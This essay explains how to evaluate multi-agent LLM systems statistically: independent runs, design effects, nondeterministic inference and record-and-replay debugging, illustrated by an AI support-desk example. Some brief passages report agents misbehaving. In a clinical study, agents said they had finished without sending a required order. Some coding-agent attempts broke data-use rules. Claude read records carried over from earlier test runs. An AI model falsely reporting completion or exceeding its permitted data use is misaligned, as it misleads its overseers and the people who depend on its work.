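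The result of a snapshot test also depends on how long the continuation runs. If the harness discards everything the agents write after each test ticket, the test still compares the versions given one fixed history. If their notes persist, the two versions' states start to diverge from the first ticket. Letting notes persist is closer to the company's situation, because it would install the new billing agent on its existing queue. In the example, the new version would start 6 points ahead, while it still had the long notes to read. As tickets closed and short notes replaced the long ones, its lead would shrink and it would eventually fall 4 points behind. A one-week trial would therefore favour the new version, even though a trial of several months could favour the old one.

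## Why agents in one run are not independent observations

Even when a tester holds the state fixed, failures across tickets or agents can be copies of a single mistake. If ten billing agents share a queue and nine of them refund annual subscriptions wrongly, eight of the nine may have copied the mistake from the queue.

### What counts as a replicate

A replicate is one independent repetition of an experiment, and only replicates should count toward the sample size in a statistical test. Pseudoreplication means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give a simple example. A researcher who suspects that male mice have heavier brains than female mice could weigh one brain of each sex five times, or five brains of each sex once. Both plans produce ten numbers, but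 the first compares only two mice. Trained scientists often make this mistake. Lazic and his colleagues checked 200 studies in which researchers treated animals and measured the effect on their offspring. Only 22% counted the right unit, 46% did not, and the rest gave too little detail to tell.

Something counts as a replicate only if the experimenter assigns it to a condition independently of the others, treats it independently, and keeps it from influencing the others. The ten billing agents fail all three requirements if the company installs a new version on all of them at once and lets them read one another's notes.

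The same mistake occurs in computing. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run. A student who uses a million as the sample size gets a tiny margin of error, although the experiment has only one unit, the run, observed a million times. He usually recommends reducing each run to one number, such as its average delay, and doing the statistics on those numbers.

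Interference, in which one agent's treatment or behaviour changes another agent's outcome, breaks the last of the three conditions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* notes that breastfeeding one baby rarely changes another's weight, but that in crowded conditions a baby who is not breastfed may catch more infections and pass them on. Similarly, when old and new billing agents read each other's notes, the old ones may improve too, and a comparison would then understate the new version's effect. Agents can also interfere without exchanging messages. In a simulated social network from *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (2025), agents influence one another through their feeds, because each decides what to engage with partly based on what its friends engaged with.

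Interference can also distort the apparent certainty of a result without changing the average. Lazic and colleagues imagine students copying from each other while the examiner is out of the room. Their scores become more alike, so the margin of error is too small. If the weaker students mostly copy from the stronger ones, the average is wrong as well.

### What fifty agents are worth

Most dependence between agents in a run is partial, and a standard formula converts it into a number of lost observations. Let m be the number of agents per run and r the within-run correlation, the share of total variance that lies between runs. The value of r ranges from 0, when agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, to 1, when every agent in a run gives the same result.

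If each agent's result has variance σ², the average over one run has variance

[mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first term adds up the agents' variances, and the second adds the covariance of every ordered pair of agents. If the agents were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Dependence multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

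| Correlation within a run (r) | Design effect for 10 agents | What 5 runs of 10 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

At r = 0.5, the true margin of error is about 2.3 times what a tester would calculate by treating the 50 agents as independent. Adding agents to each run hardly helps, but doubling the number of runs doubles the effective number of observations. That number can never exceed the number of runs divided by r, so five runs of 1,000 agents each would still be equivalent to only ten independent observations.

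An r of 0.5 is high by the standards of other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations found in practice between 0 and 0.20. However, agents in one run may be more strongly correlated than students in a seminar group, because the agents start as copies of one another and then read everything the others write.

Agents that do can end up near r = 1. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied naming games, in which agents repeatedly talk in pairs about what to call something. In his mathematical model, each agent holds a probability for each possible name. A speaker draws one name at random from its own probabilities, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

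new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × message

If speakers sent their full probabilities instead of a randomly drawn name, a population that began with no preference would never develop one. The random draws create the preference because an arbitrary early choice becomes evidence for the next agent, and agreement can build from there. When Tanaka ran the game with 24 copies of GPT-4o and three names, different names won in different trials. Asking all 24 agents at the end of one trial would therefore provide only one independent observation of which name wins.

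Population size also affects how much outcomes vary between runs. When 8 agents chose between "dog" and "cat", the outcome varied considerably, but with 800 agents, a weak bias towards "cat" consistently led the population to choose it. One run with 800 agents would have given the typical result, but a tester would need several runs to know that.

r can be below 1 even when the agents in an ensemble communicate. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), another study of how agents form conventions, only a minority of runs settled on a single convention within 400 rounds. The median run had three or fewer conventions left after about 200 rounds. A run that splits into blocs is worth more than one observation, but working out how much more requires estimating r.

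### The SocCogEval experiment

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tests whether agents lose their independence when they talk to each other. Its experiment, SocCogEval, puts eight agents in each run, all with the same model (Qwen3-122B-FP8), instructions and settings. At the start, the agents can differ only in their private briefs, documents that frame the task around certain values.

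The task is to divide a budget among five headings. The budget is a $10 million community grant in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million to help a manufacturing and technology firm adopt AI in the Riverton scenario. In runs with conversation, the agents talk for 30 rounds. Each round has four two-agent conversations of six turns each, and a memory module carries information to the next round.

Before and after each run, every agent fills in the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The agent rates each item from 1 to 5, and the ratings yield scores for five traits, such as extraversion. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five scores. Averaging drift over the eight agents gives one number per run.

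| Condition | Runs per scenario | Mean drift, Greenfield | Mean drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two briefs, and conversation within each group of four | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| No briefs, and the same conversation | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Two briefs, no conversation | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| No briefs, no conversation | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| Two briefs, and each agent writes alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |

In a sixth condition, all eight agents had the same brief and could talk to anyone. This condition differs from the first in two ways, so the researchers use it only for description.

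An agent's questionnaire scores drift even if nothing happens to the agent, because the model answers with some randomness. The main comparison is therefore between agents that only had briefs and agents that had briefs and also talked. Conversation added 0.917 points of drift in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait on the five-point scale.

To judge whether chance could explain this difference, Zheng and colleagues used an exact permutation test on the 13 run averages in each scenario. There are 1,287 ways to label eight of them "talked" and five "did not". If conversation had no effect, every labelling would be equally likely. In Greenfield, the true labelling gives the largest difference, so p = 1/1,287, or 0.0008, the lowest value this test can produce. In Riverton, five labellings, including the true one, give a difference at least as large as the one observed,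 so p = 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

Random variation in the answers does not fully explain the drift. When the researchers gave the saved agents the questionnaire again with the randomness switched off, the agents that had not talked answered identically both times. The difference between the two conditions grew to 1.227 and 1.094.

Results for other models were mixed. In comparisons of eight runs against five, conversation had a significant effect in both scenarios for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini, and in one scenario for Llama-4-Scout. GPT-4.1-mini showed little change (+0.11 and +0.003). GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire almost at random, so its results are uninformative.

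An earlier set of five models had only three runs per condition. Averaged over the two scenarios, conversation increased drift in all five (p = 0.031 in a one-sided test of direction). But the runs labelled DeepSeek-V3 used the provider's name "deepseek-chat" with conversation and "deepseek-v4-flash" without it, and nobody recorded the exact versions, so any difference could come from the model rather than the conversation. Without that comparison, drift increased in four out of four models, and p rises to 0.0625. Zheng and colleagues disclose the mismatch and don't treat the two conditions as confirmed to have used the same version.

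### A shift in the average is not a correlation

The paper concludes that interacting agents lose their independence, so each interacting population counts as one replicate. This is a sound rule for designing experiments, but the drift in personality scores gives it little support.

Much of the drift appears without conversation. In the last condition in the table, each agent made three private writing calls and one memory update per round, matching the 720 writing calls and 240 memory calls planned for each run with conversation. The instructions forbade the agents to address or imagine another person. These agents still drifted more than agents with briefs alone, by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, which is about three quarters of the effect of conversation. The remaining gap between conversation and private writing was 0.230 in Greenfield (p = 0.143) and 0.200 in Riverton (p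 = 0.392).

With so few runs, conversation itself may have added anywhere from nothing to half a point. The match is also imperfect, because the amount of text produced was not recorded for the runs with conversation. Still, a long history of almost any kind seems to account for most of the shift, and spending 30 rounds writing to itself does not make an agent dependent on its neighbours.

A shift in the average also doesn't show that agents within a run are correlated. If every student in every exam room gets a harder paper, the average falls, but the students' scores remain as independent as before. Copying makes scores in the same room more alike than scores in different rooms. To detect dependence among agents, a tester has to compare the variance within runs with the variance between runs.

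Zheng and colleagues report the within-run correlation of drift in an appendix. Among agents that talked, it was −0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton. Among agents with briefs but no conversation, it was 0.129 in Greenfield and 0.043 in Riverton. The paper's warning about a design effect of up to 1.91 is based on the 0.129 figure, which comes from agents that never spoke to each other. By the paper's calculation, the 64 talking agents in Greenfield count as 64 independent observations, and the 40 silent agents there count as 21.

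The spread of the run averages is also inconclusive. If conversation made the agents in each run drift by similar amounts, the averages of different runs should move further apart. The variance of these averages was 4.11 times that of the runs without conversation in Riverton, which fits this prediction, but only 0.47 times in Greenfield. The directions of change were mostly consistent across runs. Extraversion and neuroticism rose in all eight Greenfield runs, and agreeableness fell in all eight Riverton runs. But a change shared by every run shifts the overall average, so it doesn't show that agents within a run depend on each other. Variance estimates from five or eight runs are crude, so these results don't show that the agents were independent either.

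The agents' writing about the budget is better evidence of mutual influence. In Greenfield, agents shared more wording with their own group than with the other group, and the difference grew from 0.059 in round 5 to 0.087 in round 30. Among agents writing alone, it stayed at about 0.025. Part of the rise probably comes from vocabulary picked up in conversation, which is still a form of copying.

The value of r therefore applies only to one outcome in one setting. The same eight agents can give nearly independent answers to a personality questionnaire but clearly dependent answers about the subject they discussed. In the support desk, r could be near 1 for the refund rule that everyone reads in the queue and near 0 for the length of replies. A tester who has no good estimate of r for the outcome being measured should count runs rather than agents.

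### The fewest runs that can show a difference

Treating each run as one observation limits how small a p-value an exact permutation test can produce, however large the effect. With three runs of each version, there are 20 ways to assign the version labels. Even if every run of the new version beats every run of the old one, swapping the labels gives an equally large difference in the other direction. A two-sided test counts both assignments, so p cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.1.

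| Runs of each version | Possible labellings | Lowest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |

SocCogEval includes a comparison limited by this floor. To check that the memory module was not causing the drift, Zheng and colleagues switched it off and compared three runs with briefs and conversation against three with neither. In Greenfield, the averages were 2.00, 2.25 and 3.19 against 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69. Every run in the first group averaged higher than every run in the second, but the exact test still gives p = 0.10, the smallest value possible with three runs per group. Treating the 48 agents as separate observations gives p = 0.00000006 from the same questionnaires. The researchers rightly call the result exploratory.

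A t-test can give a lower p-value from three runs, but only by assuming how run averages are distributed, and three runs are too few to check that assumption.

The lower limit on the p-value affects larger studies too. *Delivered, Not Used* has 8,000 task attempts but only four histories for each of its four memory configurations, so a permutation test on any two configurations could not give a p-value below 0.029. Comparing all six pairs with the usual correction for multiple tests would require a p-value of about 0.008, which is impossible with four histories per configuration. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten runs and considers thirty comfortable.

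A single run can still show that something is possible, such as a false refund rule spreading through a whole support desk in a week. *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn* argues that ecologists can take the pseudoreplication objection too far, particularly with natural experiments, whose conditions researchers can't control. A company with one live support desk is in a similar position. It can learn a lot from one month of operation, but it can't use the number of agents to calculate how a second month would turn out.

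### Thirty runs of a simulated forum

Long simulations with many agents are often run only once, but *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 runs of the same simulation. Each run simulated 30 days on a technology forum modelled on part of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. The agents used Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored model that the researchers could run themselves. Each run began with 50 agents, and others joined and left each day, so about 610 took part in total. The researchers compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum.

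Tomašević and colleagues treated each of their 30 runs as one observation and calculated a 99% confidence interval for each measure from the run averages. Counting each agent as an observation would have inflated the sample size to more than 18,000.

| Measure | Simulation, mean (standard deviation across runs) | Real forum, mean (standard deviation across periods) |
|---|---|---|
| New threads | 593 (32) | 569 (146) |
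| Comments | 904 (46) | 733 (263) |
| Daily active users | 37.3 (1.4) | 32.7 (9.8) |
| Share of users in the densely connected core | 19.6% (2.1) | 5.1% (1.9) |

The figures for the core cover only users in the largest connected part of each network. The simulated core was proportionally nearly four times as large as the real one, and the small spread between runs shows that the simulation made this error consistently. Repeated runs also showed that the simulated forum's opening posts were too hostile. A classifier gave them an average toxicity of 0.116, compared with 0.031 on the real forum, while simulated comments were slightly less toxic than real ones.

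A single run could have misled a researcher about the shape of the network. On the real forum, a few users have a very large number of connections. The upper end of the distribution of connections was compatible with a power law in 28 of the 30 periods from the real forum and in 5 of the 30 simulated runs. A researcher who ran the simulation once would have had a one-in-six chance of getting one of those five runs and reporting that the simulation reproduced this feature.

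The number of new threads varied more than four times as much between real months as between simulated ones. The simulation roughly matches an average month but hardly ever produces an unusual one. Measuring this difference in variation required more than one run.

Even 30 runs can be too few to detect a small difference. The confidence intervals for new threads in simulated and real activity overlap, but the researchers calculated that their design had only a 5% chance of detecting a difference as small as the observed one. It could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The overlap is therefore poor evidence that simulated and real activity are equal.

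The agents also had no memory of their own. The server kept the threads and each agent's current interests, and the harness put the relevant parts into each prompt. If agents write and reread private notes, a chance event early in a run could affect them for the whole month, so their runs might differ much more. The small spread on this forum therefore doesn't suggest that one run of a support desk would be enough.

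### When runs depend on one another

The 30 runs had different random seeds, the starting numbers for the simulation's random choices, but they all used one model, one set of parameters and one list of 1,000 links for agents to share. The confidence intervals therefore cover only variation between runs, not what would have happened with a different model or list, so the results support conclusions about that model on that forum. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, points out that pseudoreplication can lead researchers to apply their conclusions to the wrong population, as well as to see effects that don't exist.

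Repeating the runs would not add the missing variety. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, so a thousand runs of one model could give a very precise answer to a narrow question.

Shared inputs can also make separate runs correlated. Suppose the company runs thirty copies of its support desk in the same week, all reading the live news feed, and a large power cut on Tuesday causes a surge of complaints in every copy. If such shared events produced a correlation of only 0.1 between runs, the design effect would be 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, and the thirty runs would provide about as much evidence about an ordinary week as eight independent runs.

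A shared provider can also make agents' results dependent on each other. Lazic and colleagues describe mice that drink from one bottle. If someone accidentally doubles the drug concentration, the whole cage gets the wrong dose, and using more mice in that cage doesn't average out the error. Similarly, a silent model update affects every run that uses the provider at that moment. If a company tests the old version of its system before the update and the new version after it, the comparison can't separate the effect of the company's changes from the effect of the model update.

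Krishnamachari advises against running all of one version in the morning and all of the other in the afternoon. It is better to run the versions in pairs under the same conditions, randomise the order within each pair, and analyse the differences. A power cut or model update that affects both members of a pair equally then cancels out, though the result applies only to the feed and model used in the runs.

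Leaked memory is harder to deal with. If the harness gives two supposedly separate runs the same memory store, agents in the second run can read what agents in the first learned, much as Claude did with the code records in Anthropic's tests. Pairing does not remove this carryover between replicates, because a note from an old-version run may improve the new-version run that follows.

Statistical methods for interference that changes over time often assume that the effects of old contacts fade. In *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference*, Jia, Frazier and colleagues (2025) show that the covariance between two individuals' estimated effects shrinks exponentially with the time since they last interacted. Their proof requires that the influence of each individual's past state fades quickly and that the treatment doesn't affect who interacts with whom. Drivers in different parts of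 a city may nearly meet both conditions. Agents that share a memory store can violate the first condition if a note is unchanged after 30 days, and the second if a new agent version consults the store more often. Before counting two runs as two replicates, the tester therefore has to check that neither could read anything the other wrote.

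## Repeating a run and replaying its history

To get a second replicate, the company has to run its support desk again from the same starting state. The second run will not go exactly like the first. Whether that matters depends on what the company wants to repeat.

### Four meanings of reproducibility

Suppose that in one run the billing agent pays the dairy the same refund twice on day 9. An engineer looking for the cause wants the same events again, with every message, tool call and memory write in the same order. A manager may want only the same outcome, two refunds to the dairy, even if the agents reach it differently. A tester estimating risk wants the same distribution of outcomes. If 4 of 30 runs produced a duplicate refund in March and 5 of 30 do in April, the distribution is about the same, even though no single run was repeated exactly. A company choosing between two versions of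 the billing agent wants the same conclusion, with a second experiment favouring the same version as the first.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Thirty exact copies of one run reproduce its events, but they count as one observation and don't show how often duplicate refunds happen. Two experiments can also draw from the same distribution and produce different winners because each had too few runs.

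### Where the differences come from

One source of randomness is the draw of each next token (a word or a piece of one). The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which removes chance from this step. Some models no longer allow this. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a customer sets.

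Even at temperature 0, answers can differ because of how computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the sum, and a language model adds long lists of numbers for every token.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explained why the order changes. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The same batch gives exactly the same result every time, but the software splits its sums differently depending on the batch's size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received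 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Tools and scheduling also cause differences between runs. The payment service may answer in two seconds in one run and so slowly in the next that the harness times out and retries. If the triage and repair agents work in parallel, whichever writes to the queue first determines what the other reads. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists delays, rate limits, retries and timeouts among the sources of variation that most benchmarks don't measure.

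Trivial differences in the starting state matter too. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of agents at temperature 0 still produced different content from run to run. Each run gave the agents new names and identifiers, which entered their conversations, and later exchanges could preserve or amplify the resulting differences.

Repeating a run also requires the same model, and providers retire models. Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4, and did so on June 15 (*Model deprecations*). *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a study of repeatability dated April 2026, used that model, so anyone who wanted to repeat that part of the study through Anthropic's service had about two months. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limitations on research as one downside of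 retirement and commits the company to preserving model weights. This keeps repetition possible in principle, but outsiders can't rerun anything just because the weights are stored.

### Deterministic inference by 2026

Adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes the batching problem. After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations this way, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, then reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

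Deterministic inference for one customer may also slow requests from others. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch through the slower deterministic code and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why, in January 2026, operators used deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification. LLM-42 answers at full speed, then checks the answer and redoes any part that fails. Two later systems keep the standard fast code and control the batches instead. *CoRun* (2026) pads them to a constant shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for the runs a tester wants to compare.

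By November 2026 the slowdown from deterministic execution had become small. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Detent* that many fast routines already give the same result in any batch, and that results vary because of how the server chooses among them. Their system fixes that choice before the server starts work. On two models, each running on four graphics processors, a token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. With standard settings, a change in server load alone altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

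Detent's guarantee holds for one combination of model, hardware, software version and settings. It also depends on the rest of the server. *Vosti* (2026) points out that consistent arithmetic can't compensate for a scheduler or cache that supplies different input.

A company that runs its own model can therefore get the same answer to the same prompt at little extra cost. The support company rents its models, so it depends on what the provider offers. Microsoft, for example, warns customers that answers can vary even when the random seed is fixed and the server reports the same configuration. Determinism also guarantees the same answer only when the prompt is identical, and prompts will differ between runs if the harness puts the current time into each one.

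### When every step has to match

Small chances of a difference add up over a long run. If each step matches the original with probability 0.99, given that all earlier steps matched, the chance that 300 steps all match is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Raising the probability to 0.999 gives 74%. A month of support work would contain far more than 300 steps, so without special measures the company will almost never see the same events twice.

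Repeated runs of real agents tend to diverge at points where two continuations are almost equally likely, and often at the beginning, rather than at a constant rate. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical agents repeatedly on the same tasks. In three of its four test settings, the median first difference between runs came at the first position.

Runs can differ in their events and still produce the same outcome. Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each model ten times on each task. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the order in which an agent called its tools, but only 0.69 for the inputs it passed to them. The closing messages were identical in fewer than 5% of cases.

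Most of this variation did no harm. Yagubyan found no significant link between consistent details and correct results, because most differences were as minor as "Alice" versus "alice". But agents got 90% of runs right where tool order was very consistent, compared with 61% where it was less consistent.

These were short tasks, and nobody read the agents' wording afterwards. In the support desk, other agents read the notes the next day, so differences in wording can matter later. Other differences are serious immediately. In the clinical study, one model sometimes failed to send an order that it sent in other runs of the same task. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order, the agent said it had finished.

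### Sixty thousand attempts at a coding benchmark

The largest of these repeatability studies, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), tested single agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. It covered three models in two harnesses, at temperature 0 and at each model's recommended temperature, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

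For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. A 2-point improvement based on one run of each version may therefore be due to chance. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more repeatable. At that setting, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% in one of the harnesses. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, switching to temperature 0 lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point.

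Runs diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how a program steps through pages of results. The two runs agreed for 93 tokens, then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The run that wrote "Let me search" then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

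How many runs a comparison needs depends on the spread between runs and on the size of the gain. The usual approximation, for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where n is the number of runs of each version, σ the standard deviation between runs and δ the gain. The median σ in the study was 1.5 points, so a gain of 2 points requires 9 runs of each version and a gain of 1 point requires 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

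Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend reporting two scores that an average hides. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of m attempts, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

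Suppose agent A solves one task in all ten attempts and another in none, while agent B solves each task in five of ten attempts. Both average 50%. A's pass@2 (the chance that at least one of two attempts drawn from the ten succeeds) and pass^2 (the chance that both succeed) are also 50%, because A gets the same result every time it repeats a task. B's pass@2 is 78% and its pass^2 is 22%.

DeepSWE-preview resembled B. In the harness its developers used to train it, it solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. The figure that matters depends on whether there is a way to identify a successful attempt. A programmer with reliable tests can discard four bad repairs and keep the fifth. The billing agent pays money on its first attempt, so the company should look at pass^k.

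### From single agents to ensembles

Ensembles make the same kind of model calls, so temperature 0 won't make their runs identical either. The sample-size formula also applies to ensembles, as long as σ measures the spread between whole runs of the ensemble.

The standard deviation of 1.5 points does not carry over to the support desk. Each SWE-bench score averages 500 tasks that start afresh, so good luck on one task offsets bad luck on another. If every task were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of the score would be 50/√500, or 2.2 points. Tasks that an agent nearly always or never solves vary less, so 1.5 points is roughly what independent tasks would produce. In the support desk, one bad note can spoil many tickets in the same run. Even if the correlation between tickets were only 0.01, the variance of a 500-ticket score would be multiplied by a design effect of 1 + 499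 × 0.01, or about 6. Detecting a 2-point gain would then take 53 runs instead of 9.

The harnesses in the study also kept each conversation in full, and Bjarnason and colleagues leave the effect of compaction to future work. Compaction could make runs either more or less alike. Two runs that differ only in wording may end up with the same summary and so converge. But one summary may keep a fact that the other omits, which could make the runs diverge further.

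*CausalOdyssey* (2026) reports a small experiment on a multi-agent system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. The researchers removed one agent at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. The removed agents run only after the ranking is complete, so removing them could not affect it. Yet the share of patients whose correct disease ranked first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because each rerun also ran the ranking agent again. Someone who didn't know the order in which the agents run might have concluded that the explanation-writing agent made the diagnoses worse.

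### Consistent agents and stable conclusions

Mustahsan and colleagues propose a single number for an agent's consistency, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It works like the within-run correlation r, but groups results by task instead of by run:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

An ICC near 1 means that success depends almost entirely on which task the agent gets, while one near 0 means that it depends on luck in each attempt. A high ICC is therefore desirable, unlike a high r.

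They ran most agents 64 times on every question. On GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, the ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. GPT-4o had the lowest ICC, on the hardest questions, where it was right 6.6% of the time. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. The ICC estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts per question for structured tasks, but took at least 32 for complex reasoning.

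A gain in accuracy can be real even when the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) falls, although Mustahsan and colleagues say that a gain is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has an ICC of 1. If an improved agent solves every task 99% of the time, its ICC is 0 because no variance between tasks remains. The ICC is still useful alongside accuracy when the mix of tasks stays the same.

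Their advice to spend a fixed budget on more tasks before repeating the same ones is sounder. With a typical ratio of the two variances, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. This assumes that attempts are independent. Tickets in the same run are not, so a support desk can't get the same benefit by adding more tickets to one run.

An experiment on a single task shows how hard it can be to reproduce a conclusion. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In the main part of the study, they ran three agents on each of two models, with 52 runs per combination. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between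 the best and worst averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each combination put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

Three runs were enough for a team that wants one good program, but not for one that wants to know which agent is better. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules on using data, typically raised the score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. Nothing carried over from one run to the next in this study, but a company with a live support desk can't assume the same of its own runs.

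### Recording a run and replaying it

More runs don't help the engineer who needs to understand one particular duplicate refund. Replay can, because it feeds recorded model and tool results back to the agents instead of asking for new ones. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a system called SymTrace that replays a run up to a chosen event and lets it continue live from there:

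1. **Log.** During the original run, SymTrace intercepts every request to a model or tool. It records the request, the result and their place in the order of events. It also saves the task, the starting state and the configuration.
2. **Match.** For the replay, it restarts the real harness from the same beginning. Whenever the harness makes a request, SymTrace compares its content and position with the record. If they differ, the replay stops and reports where.
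3. **Inject.** If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded result without contacting the model or tool. The harness processes it as usual and makes its next request.
4. **Resume.** At the chosen event, SymTrace stops returning old results. It adds the change that the engineer wants to test, and all later requests go to live models and tools.

The engineer could replay the support desk up to the moment before the second refund, then instruct the billing agent to check the payment database first. If the duplicate refund disappears, differences in the earlier history can't be the reason, but chance still could be, because the agents run live from that point on. The engineer therefore needs to continue the run several times with the instruction and several times without it.

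A snapshot restores a saved state directly, whereas replay rebuilds the state by running the harness through its history again. Replay therefore works only if the harness makes the same requests as before. If the company changes the billing agent's prompt, the agent's first request no longer matches the record and the replay stops. This means replay can't be used to compare two versions over the same month.

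### How often the same failure returns

Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, three frameworks for building ensembles. They ran 200 web tasks on each, such as looking up information or changing records on a site. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Human annotators marked the earliest event in each failed run where someone could have corrected the error. The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times by rerunning the whole task and three times by replaying the recorded run up to the marked event. All runs used the same model at temperature 0.

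Rerunning reproduced the same failure in 67.97% of attempts, and replay reproduced it in 80.78%. The failure was reproduced in all three attempts for 41.42% of cases with rerunning and 52.43% with replay. The replayed part was exact every time, so something else must explain why replay did not always reproduce the failure.

In 71% of cases, SymTrace reused only two or three events before switching to live execution. Its advantage over rerunning was 9.8 percentage points in those cases, but 25.7 points when it could reuse at least nine events. This is encouraging for longer runs, although the cases with more reusable events may differ in other ways too.

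The faulty step also runs live. Three replays of one task had identical histories but ended in three different unsupported answers. In another case, Wikipedia's server had answered the original request normally but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. Replaying the faulty step from the record would reproduce the failure, but there would then be no live step to repair.

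Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring. A judge model classified whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its classifications found five clear errors. In all five, the judge missed a reproduction, so replay's true reproduction rate is probably a little higher.

### What the guarantee requires

SymTrace guarantees the replay only before the chosen event, and under four conditions. The task, starting state, program code and configuration must be the same. The harness must be deterministic given the same inputs and results. The log must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state. SymTrace may return a recorded result only after checking that the request matches.

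The third condition is hard to meet for a support desk whose agents work in parallel. SymTrace records the order of events but does not control the harness's scheduler. If the repair agent finishes first in the replay but did not in the original run, its request arrives out of order and the replay stops. A single unrecorded message can also stop the replay, and there are many chances to miss one over a month.

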